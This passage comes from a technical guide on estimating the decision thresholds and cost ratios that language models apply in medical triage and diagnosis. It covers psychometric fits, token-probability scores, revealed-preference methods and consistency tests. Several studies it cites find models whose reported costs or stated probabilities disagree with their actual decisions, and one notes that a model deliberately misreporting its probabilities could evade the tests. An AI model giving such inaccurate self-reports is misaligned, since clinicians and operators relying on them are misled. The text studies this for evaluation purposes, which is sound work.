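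A model's slope may also be less stable than its threshold. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to six models' decisions in drone navigation, clinical triage and investing. Five of the six kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks, but their order by slope changed. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The curves used each model's own risk rating from 0 to 100, so they describe caution relative to the model's beliefs, not to case probabilities.

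Some answers don't depend on the risk at all. A floor error is an "act" answer that the model would give however low the risk, and a ceiling error is a "wait" answer that it would give however high the risk. Coding mistakes and cut-off replies can cause both. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* gives the standard formula, which squeezes the S-shaped curve between the two error rates:

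share of "act" answers = floor + (1 − floor − ceiling) × S-shaped curve

Leaving out the error rates can bias the threshold. Suppose 4 of assistant A's 40 answers to case 9 had been "wait" because the replies were cut off. Those four answers would move the indifference point of a plain logistic curve from 12.0% to 12.9% and its slope from 2.1 to 1.7, even though the model's weighing of the two errors hadn't changed. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, explain how to fit such curves and check how well they match the data.

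Mistakes in the easiest cases aren't always floor or ceiling errors, because a narrow range of cases can produce similar mistakes. For this reason, *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only errors that persist at the extremes. Case 9, the last on the ladder, has a risk of only 55%, so "wait" answers there may mean that the ladder stops too early. Adding one case with a risk near 0% and another with a risk near 100% would help settle the matter.

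High error rates also separate the midpoint of the model's underlying curve from the risk at which it recommends action half the time, which are otherwise the same. With a floor of 10% and a ceiling error of 2%, a model whose midpoint is at 12% would recommend action half the time at 11%. The midpoint better reflects how the model weighs the errors, while the 11% describes the advice users get. A tester should state which one they are reporting.

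A very steep curve causes a different problem. If a model outputs "wait" 40 times in case 5 and "act" 40 times in case 6, its threshold could be anywhere between 8.3% and 12%, and software will return an arbitrarily large slope. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) uses a cut-off for a related problem. If a fitted model predicts at least 98% of choices, the study doesn't interpret the parameters that the data barely constrain. For a ladder, the result to report is the range from 8.3% to 12%, which only a new case between cases 5 and 6 would narrow.

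### More cases instead of more answers

Forty answers to one vignette show how the model responds to that vignette, but not how it would respond to another patient with the same risk. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a test result into prediction variance, which comes from different answers to the same question, and data variance, which comes from differences between questions. Repeating a question reduces only the prediction variance.

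Repeating each question brings quickly diminishing returns. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Assistant A's interval of 10.5% to 13.7% is valid only for the nine texts as written. Suppose that rewriting the ladder in different patients' voices shifts m with a standard deviation of 0.4. If all the answers came from one wording, an interval for patients in general would run from 5.8% to 23.2%. Collecting ten times as many answers to that wording would narrow it only to 5.8% to 23.0%. Spreading the original 40 answers per case over eight wordings, with five runs of each, would narrow it to about 9% to 16%.

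The interval has to be calculated with answers grouped by wording. One way is to bootstrap by repeatedly drawing whole wordings at random, with replacement, and refitting the curve each time. Another is to fit a mixed-effects model, which Cai and colleagues used because each clinician had judged several cases.

Each case still needs to be run more than once, because the model's choice can vary between runs. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the open model OLMo 3 could either answer a trivia question or abstain. Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions, and the model made the same choice all five times on only 45 of them.

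### Curves without a single threshold

Software will return a 50% point for almost any set of counts, so the tester should plot the counts first. The three invented sets below have no single usable threshold.

| Case | Case probability | Flat | Reversing | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 21 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5.7% | 25 | 11 | 18 |
| 5 | 8.3% | 23 | 18 | 20 |
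| 6 | 12.0% | 26 | 25 | 19 |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24 | 31 | 21 |
| 8 | 29.0% | 25 | 14 | 38 |
| 9 | 55.1% | 27 | 37 | 40 |

The flat curve has a fitted 50% point of around 0.1%, which would imply a cost ratio of several hundred. That estimate is meaningless because the ladder contains no case near 0.1% and the slope is too small to distinguish from zero. The flat curve shows that the evidence in the ladder barely affects this model's advice. If a model that outputs "act" all 40 times in every case has a threshold, that threshold is below 1% and the cost ratio is above 99.

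Moon's experiments produced both flat and extrapolated curves. Each prompt gave the model its own answer to a trivia question, a stated probability that the answer was correct (from 20% to 95%), and a rule to abstain below a given threshold. The curves for three versions of OLMo 2 were nearly flat, with slopes between 0.02 and 0.09, and Moon concluded that their 50% points could not be interpreted. The 50% points for three versions of Tulu 3 were extrapolated, since they all fell below 20%, the lowest probability tested. The final version of OLMo 3 had slopes of about 0.9 to 1, so its results are usable. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% in the rule produced 50% points of 55%, 64% and 68%.

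The reversing curve crosses 50% three times. It drops at case 8, which adds a recent knee operation, perhaps because the model now tells the patient to ring the surgeon in the morning. If a second ladder adds the operation at an earlier step and the drop moves with it, the tester should report the drop as a separate finding instead of averaging over it. Such irregular behaviour is not rare. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. For most of them, the fitted preference for waiting didn't rise and fall consistently with the reward and the delay.

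The two-step curve could come from a model with two thresholds. Half the wordings might switch to "act" between 3.9% and 5.7%, and the other half between 17% and 29%. A single logistic curve puts the 50% point at about 11%, which is outside both ranges. The logistic curve also fits poorly, predicting about 10 "act" answers in case 4 and 29 in case 7, when the model gave 18 and 21. Fitting each wording separately should show where the two groups differ.

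### Fixed and adaptive ladders

A fixed ladder puts every case to the model the same number of times. An adaptive ladder uses the answers so far to choose the next case, usually one near the current estimate of the threshold. This saves effort because extreme cases provide little information about the threshold. Cases 1, 2 and 9 accounted for a third of assistant A's answers but only about 3% of the information about its indifference point.

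The simplest adaptive method is binary search. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used it to find how large a delayed reward had to be before a model stopped preferring an immediate one. Each search took up to 20 steps, and the trial was recorded as "no boundary found" if the model still chose the immediate reward when the delayed one was 20 times as large.

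Binary search can easily go wrong when answers vary. A search on assistant A might start at case 5, where the model says "act" 30% of the time. A single "act" there would send the search down the ladder, away from the true threshold, and the final estimate would be below 8.3%. Collecting more answers at each step reduces this risk. So does updating a probability for every possible threshold after each answer, instead of ruling out half the ladder.

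Adaptive methods also tend to measure floor and ceiling errors poorly. *ALINE* (2025), which trains a neural network to choose the next test, placed its tests near the estimated threshold when the goal was to find the threshold and slope. In the same experiments, QUEST+, an existing adaptive method, measured the error rates less well because it mainly chose tests that helped estimate the threshold and slope. Such errors can then distort the threshold estimate. In simulations in *Psychophysics with children*, fitting a curve to all the answers afterwards gave a less biased threshold than averaging the points where an adaptive sequence changed direction.

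For a language model, a fixed ladder is usually the better choice. Answers take little effort to collect, and the base model can answer exactly the same cases. Coders can also work through the prose answers in random order, whereas an adaptive ladder needs each answer coded before the next case can be chosen. A short adaptive trial can still replace a widely spaced first set of cases.

### Varying the harm instead of the risk

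The other way to find the indifference point is to fix the case probability, p, and change the size of a harm until the model's advice switches. At that point the cost ratio must equal (1 − p)/p. The tester therefore knows the ratio from the start and uses the test to find which pair of harms has that ratio.

In case 7, the risk is 17% and the ratio is 4.9. The tester adds that the patient has no insurance and that a hospital visit will cost $100, then repeats the case, doubling the cost each time up to $12,800. If the model switches from "act" to "wait" at about $800, then, ignoring the trouble of the trip itself, its choices imply that the harm of a missed embolism is equivalent to 4.9 × $800, or about $3,900. Even an operator who doesn't think in cost ratios can see at once that this is far too low.

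A second run at a different risk tests whether the model's recommendation depends on the risk as well as the bill. In case 8 the odds are twice as high and the ratio is half as large, so the model should switch at about $1,600. If it switches at $800 again, it may be responding only to the size of the bill. If it recommends hospital at every price tested, the tester can only report a lower limit for the switching price.

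Money works better than distance here, because a long journey also delays treatment and so changes the benefit of going.

A prompt meant to find the weights a model uses by default has to describe the harms without specifying their relative weights. If the prompt states a cost ratio, the test measures how well the model follows an instruction about costs. Yamin and colleagues told models to apply cost ratios from 0.1 to 100, and compared those ratios with the ones recovered from the models' decisions. For GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on, the recovered ratios closely matched the stated ones over most of the range. For Claude models, they shifted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. For GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models with little or no reasoning, they barely changed.

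A tester could also ask the model directly for the highest bill it would accept, but having it choose between options appears to show its preferences in more detail. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct what sure payment it would accept in place of each of many gambles, and also had it make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles. The choices showed finer differences in its preferences than the stated amounts did.

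### Reading token probabilities

Some models allow a shortcut. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the question requires a one-word answer, the tester can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly and compute a score:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

For a ladder, the question might be "Should this patient get medical care tonight?" The indifference point is where the score crosses 0.5, and one pass through the model replaces 40 sampled answers. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, changes the slope of the sampled answers but not this crossing point. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the rule for choosing tokens has the same mathematical form as an economic model of noisy choice, so token scores can reveal preferences.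 But the preferences they measured changed with the prompt, so a tester needs as many wordings with scores as with sampled answers.

Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, applied this score to MedGemma, a medically tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 that can read images. They asked whether an image showed a given finding, found the best cut on one set of images, and tested it on another. The "best" cut was the one with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of true "yes" images that get a "yes") and specificity (the share of true "no" images that get a "no"). These are the results for three questions about chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, using the 27-billion-parameter model:

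| Finding in the question | Sensitivity and specificity at 0.5 | Best cut | Sensitivity and specificity at the best cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding (a normal X-ray) | 0.0 and 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.945 and 0.696 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.700 and 0.900 | 0.072 | 0.850 and 0.792 |
| Support devices | 0.994 and 0.108 | 0.899 | 0.740 and 0.819 |

At the default cut of 0.5, the model labelled every X-ray abnormal, even though its scores separated normal from abnormal X-rays well (AUROC 0.921). The cut of 0.005 made it far more useful. The sensitivity of 0.945 is easy to misread, because here it is the share of normal X-rays that the model labelled normal. The specificity of 0.696 means that the model also labelled about 30% of the abnormal X-rays normal, which would be a serious failure in a screening service.

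The best cutoff was below 0.5 for 11 of the 13 findings that Wienholt and colleagues examined, so the model answered "no" more readily than was best by their standard. Too many "no" answers produce false alarms when the question is whether an X-ray is normal, but missed cases when the question is whether it shows a pleural effusion. This suggests that the leaning towards "no" has more to do with the word than with any weighing of harms. The prompt probably contributed, because it included an instruction to answer "no" if the image was indeterminate.

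A score of 0.5 means only that the model is equally likely to say "yes" and "no", not that the chance of disease is 50%. To find the risk at a given score, the tester has to count outcomes among cases with similar scores. Suppose that 200 X-rays have scores close to 0.072 and that 50 of them show an effusion. The risk at that score is 25%, so acting on every score above it implies that a missed effusion is 3 times as bad as a false alarm. Treating 0.072 as the probability would make it 12.9 times as bad.

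Maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity also implicitly sets how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. If 100 of 1,000 patients have an effusion, one percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to one patient and one point of specificity to nine. Giving the two points equal weight therefore treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If half the patients have an effusion, the same rule treats the two errors as equally bad. The ratio depends entirely on how common the finding is, so a hospital with its own view of the two errors should choose a different cutoff.

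Wienholt and colleagues also compared MedGemma with the general-purpose Gemma 3 of the same size. These are the average AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter models:

| Images | MedGemma | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.819 | 0.535 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 0.658 | 0.533 |
| Bowel tissue | 0.783 | 0.769 |
| Skin (DERM12345) | 0.701 | 0.749 |
| Skin (HAM10000) | 0.654 | 0.681 |
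| Eyes (glaucoma) | 0.494 | 0.507 |

Medical tuning appears to have made the model much better at reading chest X-rays, including those from CheXpert, which MedGemma's developers did not use in training. Gemma 3 did slightly better than MedGemma on skin images, although MedGemma's training had included dermatology. Wienholt and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance. The AUROCs can't show whether medical tuning moved the default cutoff.

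The shortcut doesn't work with many commercial services, because they don't reveal token probabilities. If a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning may almost determine the "yes" or "no", which would push nearly every score towards 0 or 1. A one-word answer can also differ from the advice the same model gives in prose. Where token probabilities are available, a pass takes less than a tenth of a second, so the shortcut is a good way to try out many wordings before running the full ladder in prose.

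## Recovering the cost ratio from stated probabilities and decisions

A ladder needs a case probability for every vignette, but for many conditions nobody has good estimates. A second method doesn't need case probabilities. The tester asks the model how likely the condition is and, separately, what the patient should do, then finds the cost ratio that best explains the advice given the stated probabilities. The resulting threshold is on the scale of stated probabilities, not case probabilities.

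### Asking for the probability and the advice separately

The method works with any realistic cases whose stated probabilities fall on both sides of the threshold. The tester describes each case to the model and asks only for a probability, without mentioning costs or possible actions. The tester then gives the same description in a new session and asks for advice. If both questions came in one session, the first answer might influence the second, and the model's advice would look more consistent than it is for real users.

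In their triage study, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care now and, in a separate session, for a yes or no on whether the patient should go to the emergency room. Whether someone "needs" emergency care depends partly on how bad a missed case would be, so a cautious model might answer 90% for a patient with a 10% chance of a clot in the lung. The stated probability would then already include some of the model's weighing of errors, and the recovered cost ratio would be too low. Asking how likely the patient is to have a clot avoids this problem.

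### The curve that the costs imply

The expected costs are the same as before, (1 − p) × C_needless for acting and p × C_missed for waiting, except that p is now the stated probability. Because a model's answers vary, the method adds a random amount to the cost of each option. The usual assumption is that these amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, because the difference between two Gumbel variables follows the S-shaped logistic curve. The log odds of acting are then the difference between the two expected costs, divided by β, the size of the random part:

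log-odds of acting = [p × C_missed − (1 − p) × C_needless] / β

Collecting the terms that contain p gives a straight line:

log-odds of acting = a + b·p

Here a = −C_needless/β and b = (C_needless + C_missed)/β. At the threshold the model acts half the time, so the log odds are zero and

p* = −a/b

Since −a is C_needless/β and a + b is C_missed/β, the cost ratio is

C_missed / C_needless = (a + b)/(−a)

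Suppose an assistant has assessed 600 patients for a clot in the lung. These invented counts group the patients by the probability it stated:

| Stated probability | Patients | "Act" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 16 |
| 5% | 100 | 23 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 |
| 20% | 100 | 77 |
| 30% | 100 | 94 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |

An ordinary logistic regression of the advice on the stated probability gives a = −2 and b = 16, after rounding. The threshold is 2/16, or 12.5%, and the cost ratio is (−2 + 16)/2 = 7. The 95% intervals, which account only for chance variation in the answers, are about 11% to 14% for the threshold and 6.2 to 8 for the cost ratio.

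The individual costs remain unknown. With β = 1, the fit implies a cost of 2 for a needless action and 14 for a missed case. But costs of 20 and 140 with β = 10 give the same a and b, and therefore the same advice for every patient, so no amount of data could distinguish the two pairs. Researchers usually set β to 1 and report only the ratio.

Some fits have no usable threshold. If the intercept a is above zero, the model acts more than half the time even when its stated risk is zero, and the formula gives a negative cost ratio. If a is just below zero, a tiny change in the data can double the ratio.

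The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. With a = −2, the curve predicts that the assistant acts on 12% of patients to whom it gives no chance of a clot. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) avoids this by using the log odds of the belief in place of p, as the ladder does with case probabilities. Fitted to the counts above, this form gives a threshold of 9.6% and a cost ratio of 9.5. It fits these counts worse, predicting 52 "act" answers at a stated 10% when the assistant gave 40. A tester should fit both forms, especially if the threshold is low. If they fit equally well but give different estimates, the reported uncertainty should include the difference.

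### Adding a third option

A model's answer often defers the decision, for example by telling the patient to ask a nurse. The method can treat deferral as a third option with its own cost, C_defer, which is the same whether or not the condition is present. Each option's share of the answers is then proportional to e^(−expected cost/β), and the fit produces two ratios, C_missed/C_needless and C_defer/C_needless.

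Suppose a needless action costs 1, a missed case costs 7 and a deferral costs 0.35. Waiting has the lowest expected cost when the risk is below 0.35/7, or 5%. Acting has the lowest when the risk is above 1 − 0.35, or 65%, and deferring has the lowest in between. These two boundaries are like Pauker and Kassirer's testing and test-treatment thresholds. At a risk of 12.5%, acting and waiting both have an expected cost of 0.875, and at any other risk one of them costs less, so deferring would never be the best option if it cost more than 0.875.

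If the only categories are "act" and "wait", the tester has to count each deferral as one or the other. Counting deferrals as "act" would put this model's threshold near 5%, and counting them as "wait" would put it near 65%. The three-option version is therefore necessary for a model that defers often.

### Four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues used the three-option version in their diagnosis study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* The models judged whether patients had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, a fever, or (in crying infants) colic. The heart and diabetes cases came from patient and survey data, and the fever and colic cases came from Bayesian networks that clinicians had specified. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They first asked each model whether it could make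 a decision, and counted a "no" as deferral.

The consistency score measures how well a set of costs explained a model's behaviour. It is the percentage of cases in which the model chose the option with the lowest expected cost, which the team calculated from the stated probability and those costs. The last column of this table gives the score after the team put the model's stated probability into the decision prompt and estimated the costs again.

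| Model | Costs the model reported in general | Costs it reported for each case | Costs recovered from its decisions | Recovered costs, with the stated probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

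The recovered costs explained the decisions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 far better than the reported costs. The models' reports usually exaggerated how much worse a missed case was than a needless diagnosis. For Llama, the recovered costs had almost no advantage. In three of the four tasks, the costs Llama reported for each case matched its decisions better than the recovered costs. This can happen because the fit maximizes the probability of all the answers together, which does not always maximize the number of answers matched. The result also suggests that Llama's decisions follow its stated probabilities only loosely.

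A high consistency score can be misleading because some models deferred in almost every case on some tasks. Any set of costs that favors deferral strongly enough will match such a model's decisions nearly perfectly, so the score gives almost no information about how the model weighs a missed case against a needless action. For example, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6% on diabetes, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often it deferred. Testers should compare the score with the one they would get by always predicting the model's most common answer.

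The self-report result also has a weakness, because the prompt asked what the relative costs "should be". A model could answer that sensibly while its own decisions followed different costs. A fairer test would ask about the model's own decisions. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes such a test on fine-tuned models. The researchers tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents, then asked the models to rate, from −100 to 100, how heavily they had weighted each of five attributes. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a later review, the reported weights correlated with the weights behind the choices at 0.54 and 0.50 for the two models. Further tuning on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75.

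The weights were random, so these models could not have inferred them from common sense. But the tuning may have stored a fact about each agent that the model later retrieved, in which case the reports are weak evidence of how it reached any one decision. A correlation of 0.75 is also too weak for setting a threshold. If a model reported every cost ratio at three times its real value, the reports would correlate perfectly with the real ratios, but every threshold calculated from them would be too low.

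The models deferred less when the prompt included a probability, so the implied cost of deferral rose (last column of the table). Supplying the true probability of the condition had a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the true probabilities would reduce the harm from errors if the models kept their original cost ratios. These predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual reductions (−0.26). When they re-estimated the cost ratios from the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75. The added probability had evidently changed the models' cost ratios as well as their estimates of the risk. A hospital that passes a risk score to its assistant with each patient's message should therefore measure the threshold with that score in the prompt.

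### Emergency triage

The triage study by Yamin and colleagues covered more models but only two options, sending the patient to the emergency room or not. The team tested Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, each at three reasoning levels, for a total of 18 configurations. The cases came from the ChatGPT Health test. The team mainly used 576 case variants to compare the models with physicians' verdicts, leaving out 384 borderline ones. Recovering a cost ratio doesn't require verdicts, so for that the team could also use the borderline variants and 288 textbook ones, or 1,248 in all.

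Every default cost ratio favoured avoiding missed emergencies, but the strength of that preference ranged from moderate to strong depending on the model and its reasoning level. The models' ability to rank patients varied much less. With high reasoning, AUROCs were 0.95 to 0.99 on the 576 variants and still 0.88 to 0.94 on all 1,248, where borderline patients counted as emergencies.

A rule that sent in everyone above the recovered threshold generally matched 80% to 100% of a model's decisions. These scores are higher than those in the diagnosis study, perhaps because the models had only two options and most were newer.

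A model can have a cost ratio that favours safety on the stated scale and still miss most emergencies. On the 1,248 variants, GPT-5-mini sent only 42% of the patients who counted as emergencies to the emergency room. Most of the patients who counted as emergencies were borderline, meaning the physicians had accepted either the emergency room or a doctor within 24–48 hours. A model could reasonably give such a patient a low probability of needing the emergency room tonight, and so keep the patient at home even with a low threshold.

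Two caveats apply to what the study implies about ChatGPT Health. First, a high threshold explains only part of the service's shortfall in catching emergencies. The unexplained part was much smaller on the larger set of cases, and may exist because the service's decisions do not follow any single cost ratio. Second, the team could not reproduce the service, because the version in the original test is no longer available and OpenAI has not published the service's system prompt or safeguards. Of the models tested, GPT-5-mini with medium or high reasoning agreed most often with the service's published decisions. That makes it a sensible stand-in, but its threshold may differ from ChatGPT Health's.

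### Telling a model which costs to use

An operator who wants a cost ratio other than the default can state it in the prompt. In the triage study, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed such instructions closely when they reasoned first, and the Claude models less so. GPT-5.4 followed them even with minimal reasoning. Stating the threshold as a probability had much the same effect as stating the costs. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit raised the share of emergencies it caught by about 50%, with no increase in needless visits. Lowering the threshold usually increases needless visits, so the instruction may also have made the model's decisions follow its probabilities more closely.

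The diagnosis study found less reliable control. Prompting usually moved the cost ratios towards the requested ones, but DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way and Llama was the most likely to overshoot. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, defined as covering 80% to 120% of the distance to the requested ratio. The team's method still described the prompts' effects well. When the team assumed that a model had fully adopted the requested costs, the predicted reduction in harm had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reduction. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs recovered from the model's new decisions.

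Small open models may barely respond to a stated threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions and told them to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level. At a level of 75%, adding one line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the level from 50% to 90% should have increased the abstention rate, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. A tester who tried only one level would have concluded that the models were following the rule. An operator who writes a cost ratio into a medical assistant's prompt should therefore test at least two ratios in otherwise identical prompts and check that the advice changes.

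Models rarely decline to decide when the prompt leaves out a cost. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models decisions in which one or both costs might be missing. When asked for a direct answer, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning them for this task, again with direct answers, raised the figure to between 85% and 99.7%.

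An operator can also leave the prompt unchanged and apply a threshold to the stated probabilities outside the model. The triage study suggests using a modest number of cases that local clinicians have reviewed to choose the threshold, which also corrects for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. The reviewed cases have to resemble the ones the assistant will get. In Moon's experiments, an external threshold of 75% that relied on calibration from one set of trivia questions did worse on another set than letting the models decide whether to answer or abstain.

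### Whether the stated probability drives the advice

The main objection to the method is that the stated probability may be largely unrelated to the advice. The model produces both as text, in answer to different questions. If the stated probability isn't the estimate behind the model's decisions, the recovered cost ratio is wrong even if the curve fits well. Suppose every stated probability were twice the estimate behind the decisions. A stated threshold of 12.5% would then correspond to an actual threshold of 6.25%, and the real cost ratio would be 15 instead of 7.

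For small models the objection is serious. The six in the training study received explicit costs and had to give a probability and a decision in the same response. When asked for a direct answer, every one of them contradicted its own probability in between a quarter and a half of its decisions. Their probabilities also moved when the costs appeared, although the evidence was the same. Some movement is inevitable, because a model rarely gives exactly the same number twice. To allow for this, the team compared one probability from the decision prompt with the average of five from a prompt without costs. If nothing but chance separates them, the average gap should be

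floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_d² + σ_s²/5)

where σ_d is the spread of repeated answers to the decision prompt and σ_s is the spread of repeated answers to the plain one. If both spreads are 5 percentage points, the floor is 4.4 points. An observed gap of 12 points would leave an excess of √(12² − 4.4²), or about 11 points. The six models had excesses of 16 to 24 points.

The team fine-tuned each model to repeat its original probability and choose the option that this probability implied. This reduced the excess to between 2 and 12 points and made the contradictions less common. But when the costs came in a kind of description not used in training, the models that gave direct answers still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions. Ordinary medical or legal tuning isn't designed to make a model's probabilities and decisions agree, so a tester can't assume that it does.

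Larger models answer more consistently. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. From the answers, they inferred a single underlying degree of belief for each case and used it to predict held-out answers. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers. In weak models, it had much less. The weaker models' thresholds also changed with the wording, and were often higher when the prompt described the same decision as a bet.

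Smolin and Wilder also found a problem with using separate sessions. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case several times, and sampled several probabilities after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. A model that reasons afresh in each session may therefore base its advice on a somewhat different probability from the one it stated. Asking for the probability several times and averaging the answers reduces this problem.

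In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues found that averaging five stated probabilities per case changed the median cost ratio by less than 2%. Adding random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed it by at most 2.5%. Mentioning the costs when asking for the probability had a larger effect, particularly for Llama. For three of the four models, it also made the stated probability a worse summary of what the decisions revealed, which is a good reason to keep costs out of the probability question.

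The first two checks suggest that random error isn't a serious problem, but they can't detect probabilities that are all too high or all too low. They may also understate the effect of random error at very low thresholds. The random errors had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which is as large as the threshold for a model that acts at 5%.

### Two tests of consistency

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that require no assumption about a model's costs. The first, sufficiency, checks whether the stated probability contains everything the model has inferred about a patient's risk. If it does, patients given the same probability should be equally likely to have the condition, whatever the model advises. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 20% chance of a clot and 40 of them have one, so the figure is calibrated. The model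 sends 100 of them to hospital, of whom 30 have a clot, and keeps 100 at home, of whom 10 do. The patients sent to hospital were at higher risk, so the advice must reflect information that the stated 20% leaves out. A fitted curve would be too flat because it would count this split as random variation.

The second test, monotonicity, requires the model to move towards acting as its stated probability rises. The team proved that a model passes both tests exactly when some roughly rational adviser who believed the stated probabilities could have made the same decisions.

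The tests covered the same four tasks and four configurations as the diagnosis study. All 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't help. The failures were mostly small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5% to 6% for these models, compared with 15% for Llama. Results on the monotonicity test were better. In nine combinations, the model was clearly more likely to act as its stated probability rose, and six more were consistent with a curve that is flat in places. In the remaining combination, Llama on the fever cases, the model became less likely to act.

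The sufficiency test requires knowing which patients had the condition, so a tester who chose this method because they lacked outcome data can run only the monotonicity test. Yamin and colleagues point out that even both tests together could not detect a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its probabilities, so a sensible use of the results is to reject models that fail badly. For a model like Llama 4 Scout, a ladder with known case probabilities is safer.

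### Confidence ratings are not probabilities

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* shows why testers can't use the confidence rating that many systems attach to their advice instead of asking for a probability. The study used 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a psychiatrist screened them. For each case, the chatbots received all the relevant facts in a single message and had to choose an urgency level and rate their confidence.

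The chatbots failed to recommend immediate assessment in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%). In all 23, they recommended care within 24–48 hours, often noting that the patient was getting much worse but had no active suicidal intent or other textbook sign of an emergency. Of the 1,665 available confidence ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies, so the ratings did not help identify these errors.

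A tester can't fit a curve to confidence ratings that hardly vary, because the fit depends on comparing cases with different probabilities. These ratings also measure the model's confidence in its advice rather than the probability of an emergency. A chatbot could be 95% confident that "see a doctor tomorrow" is the right advice while putting the chance of an emergency at 10%. The tester needs the chance of an emergency and has to ask for it directly. It's also worth checking how those answers are spread, since the small models' direct answers in the training study fell on a coarse grid of values. If a model only ever states 5%, 10% or 20%, the data can show only which two of those values its threshold lies between.

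The psychiatric study could still compare the chatbots' thresholds because all the chatbots had assessed the same cases. They ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to give more overly urgent advice to other patients. Of the 786 errors, 763 overstated the urgency. The researchers worked out a relabelling rule for each chatbot. A rule might, for example, change "within 24–48 hours" to "within a week". Relabelling improved accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies, even when a different model had rewritten the patients' messages. But the rewritten messages described the same 112 cases, so the rules may not work as well for new patients.

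## Using decision-curve analysis to judge the recommendations

A cost ratio describes how a model weighs the two errors, but an operator also needs to know whether the model's advice is worth following. Decision-curve analysis tests this by comparing the model with acting on everyone and with acting on no one. It identifies the thresholds at which following the model is better than either policy. These thresholds are those of patients, clinicians and operators, and the analysis doesn't by itself reveal the threshold the model applies.

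### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in 2006. It scores advice by its net benefit, which is the number of cases caught minus a weighted number of needless actions, per person assessed:

net benefit = (cases caught)/n − (needless actions)/n × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of people assessed and t is the threshold of the person who will use the advice. The weight t/(1 − t) is 1 divided by that person's cost ratio. At a threshold of 10% the weight is 1/9, so nine needless hospital visits cancel out the benefit of catching one emergency. Acting on no one always has a net benefit of zero. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains that a net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding 7 cases per 100 people with no needless actions.

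A decision curve plots net benefit against t. If a model outputs probabilities, the tester uses each t as the cut-off, so the group flagged for action changes along the curve. If a model gives only yes-or-no advice, it flags the same people at every t, and only the weight on needless actions changes.

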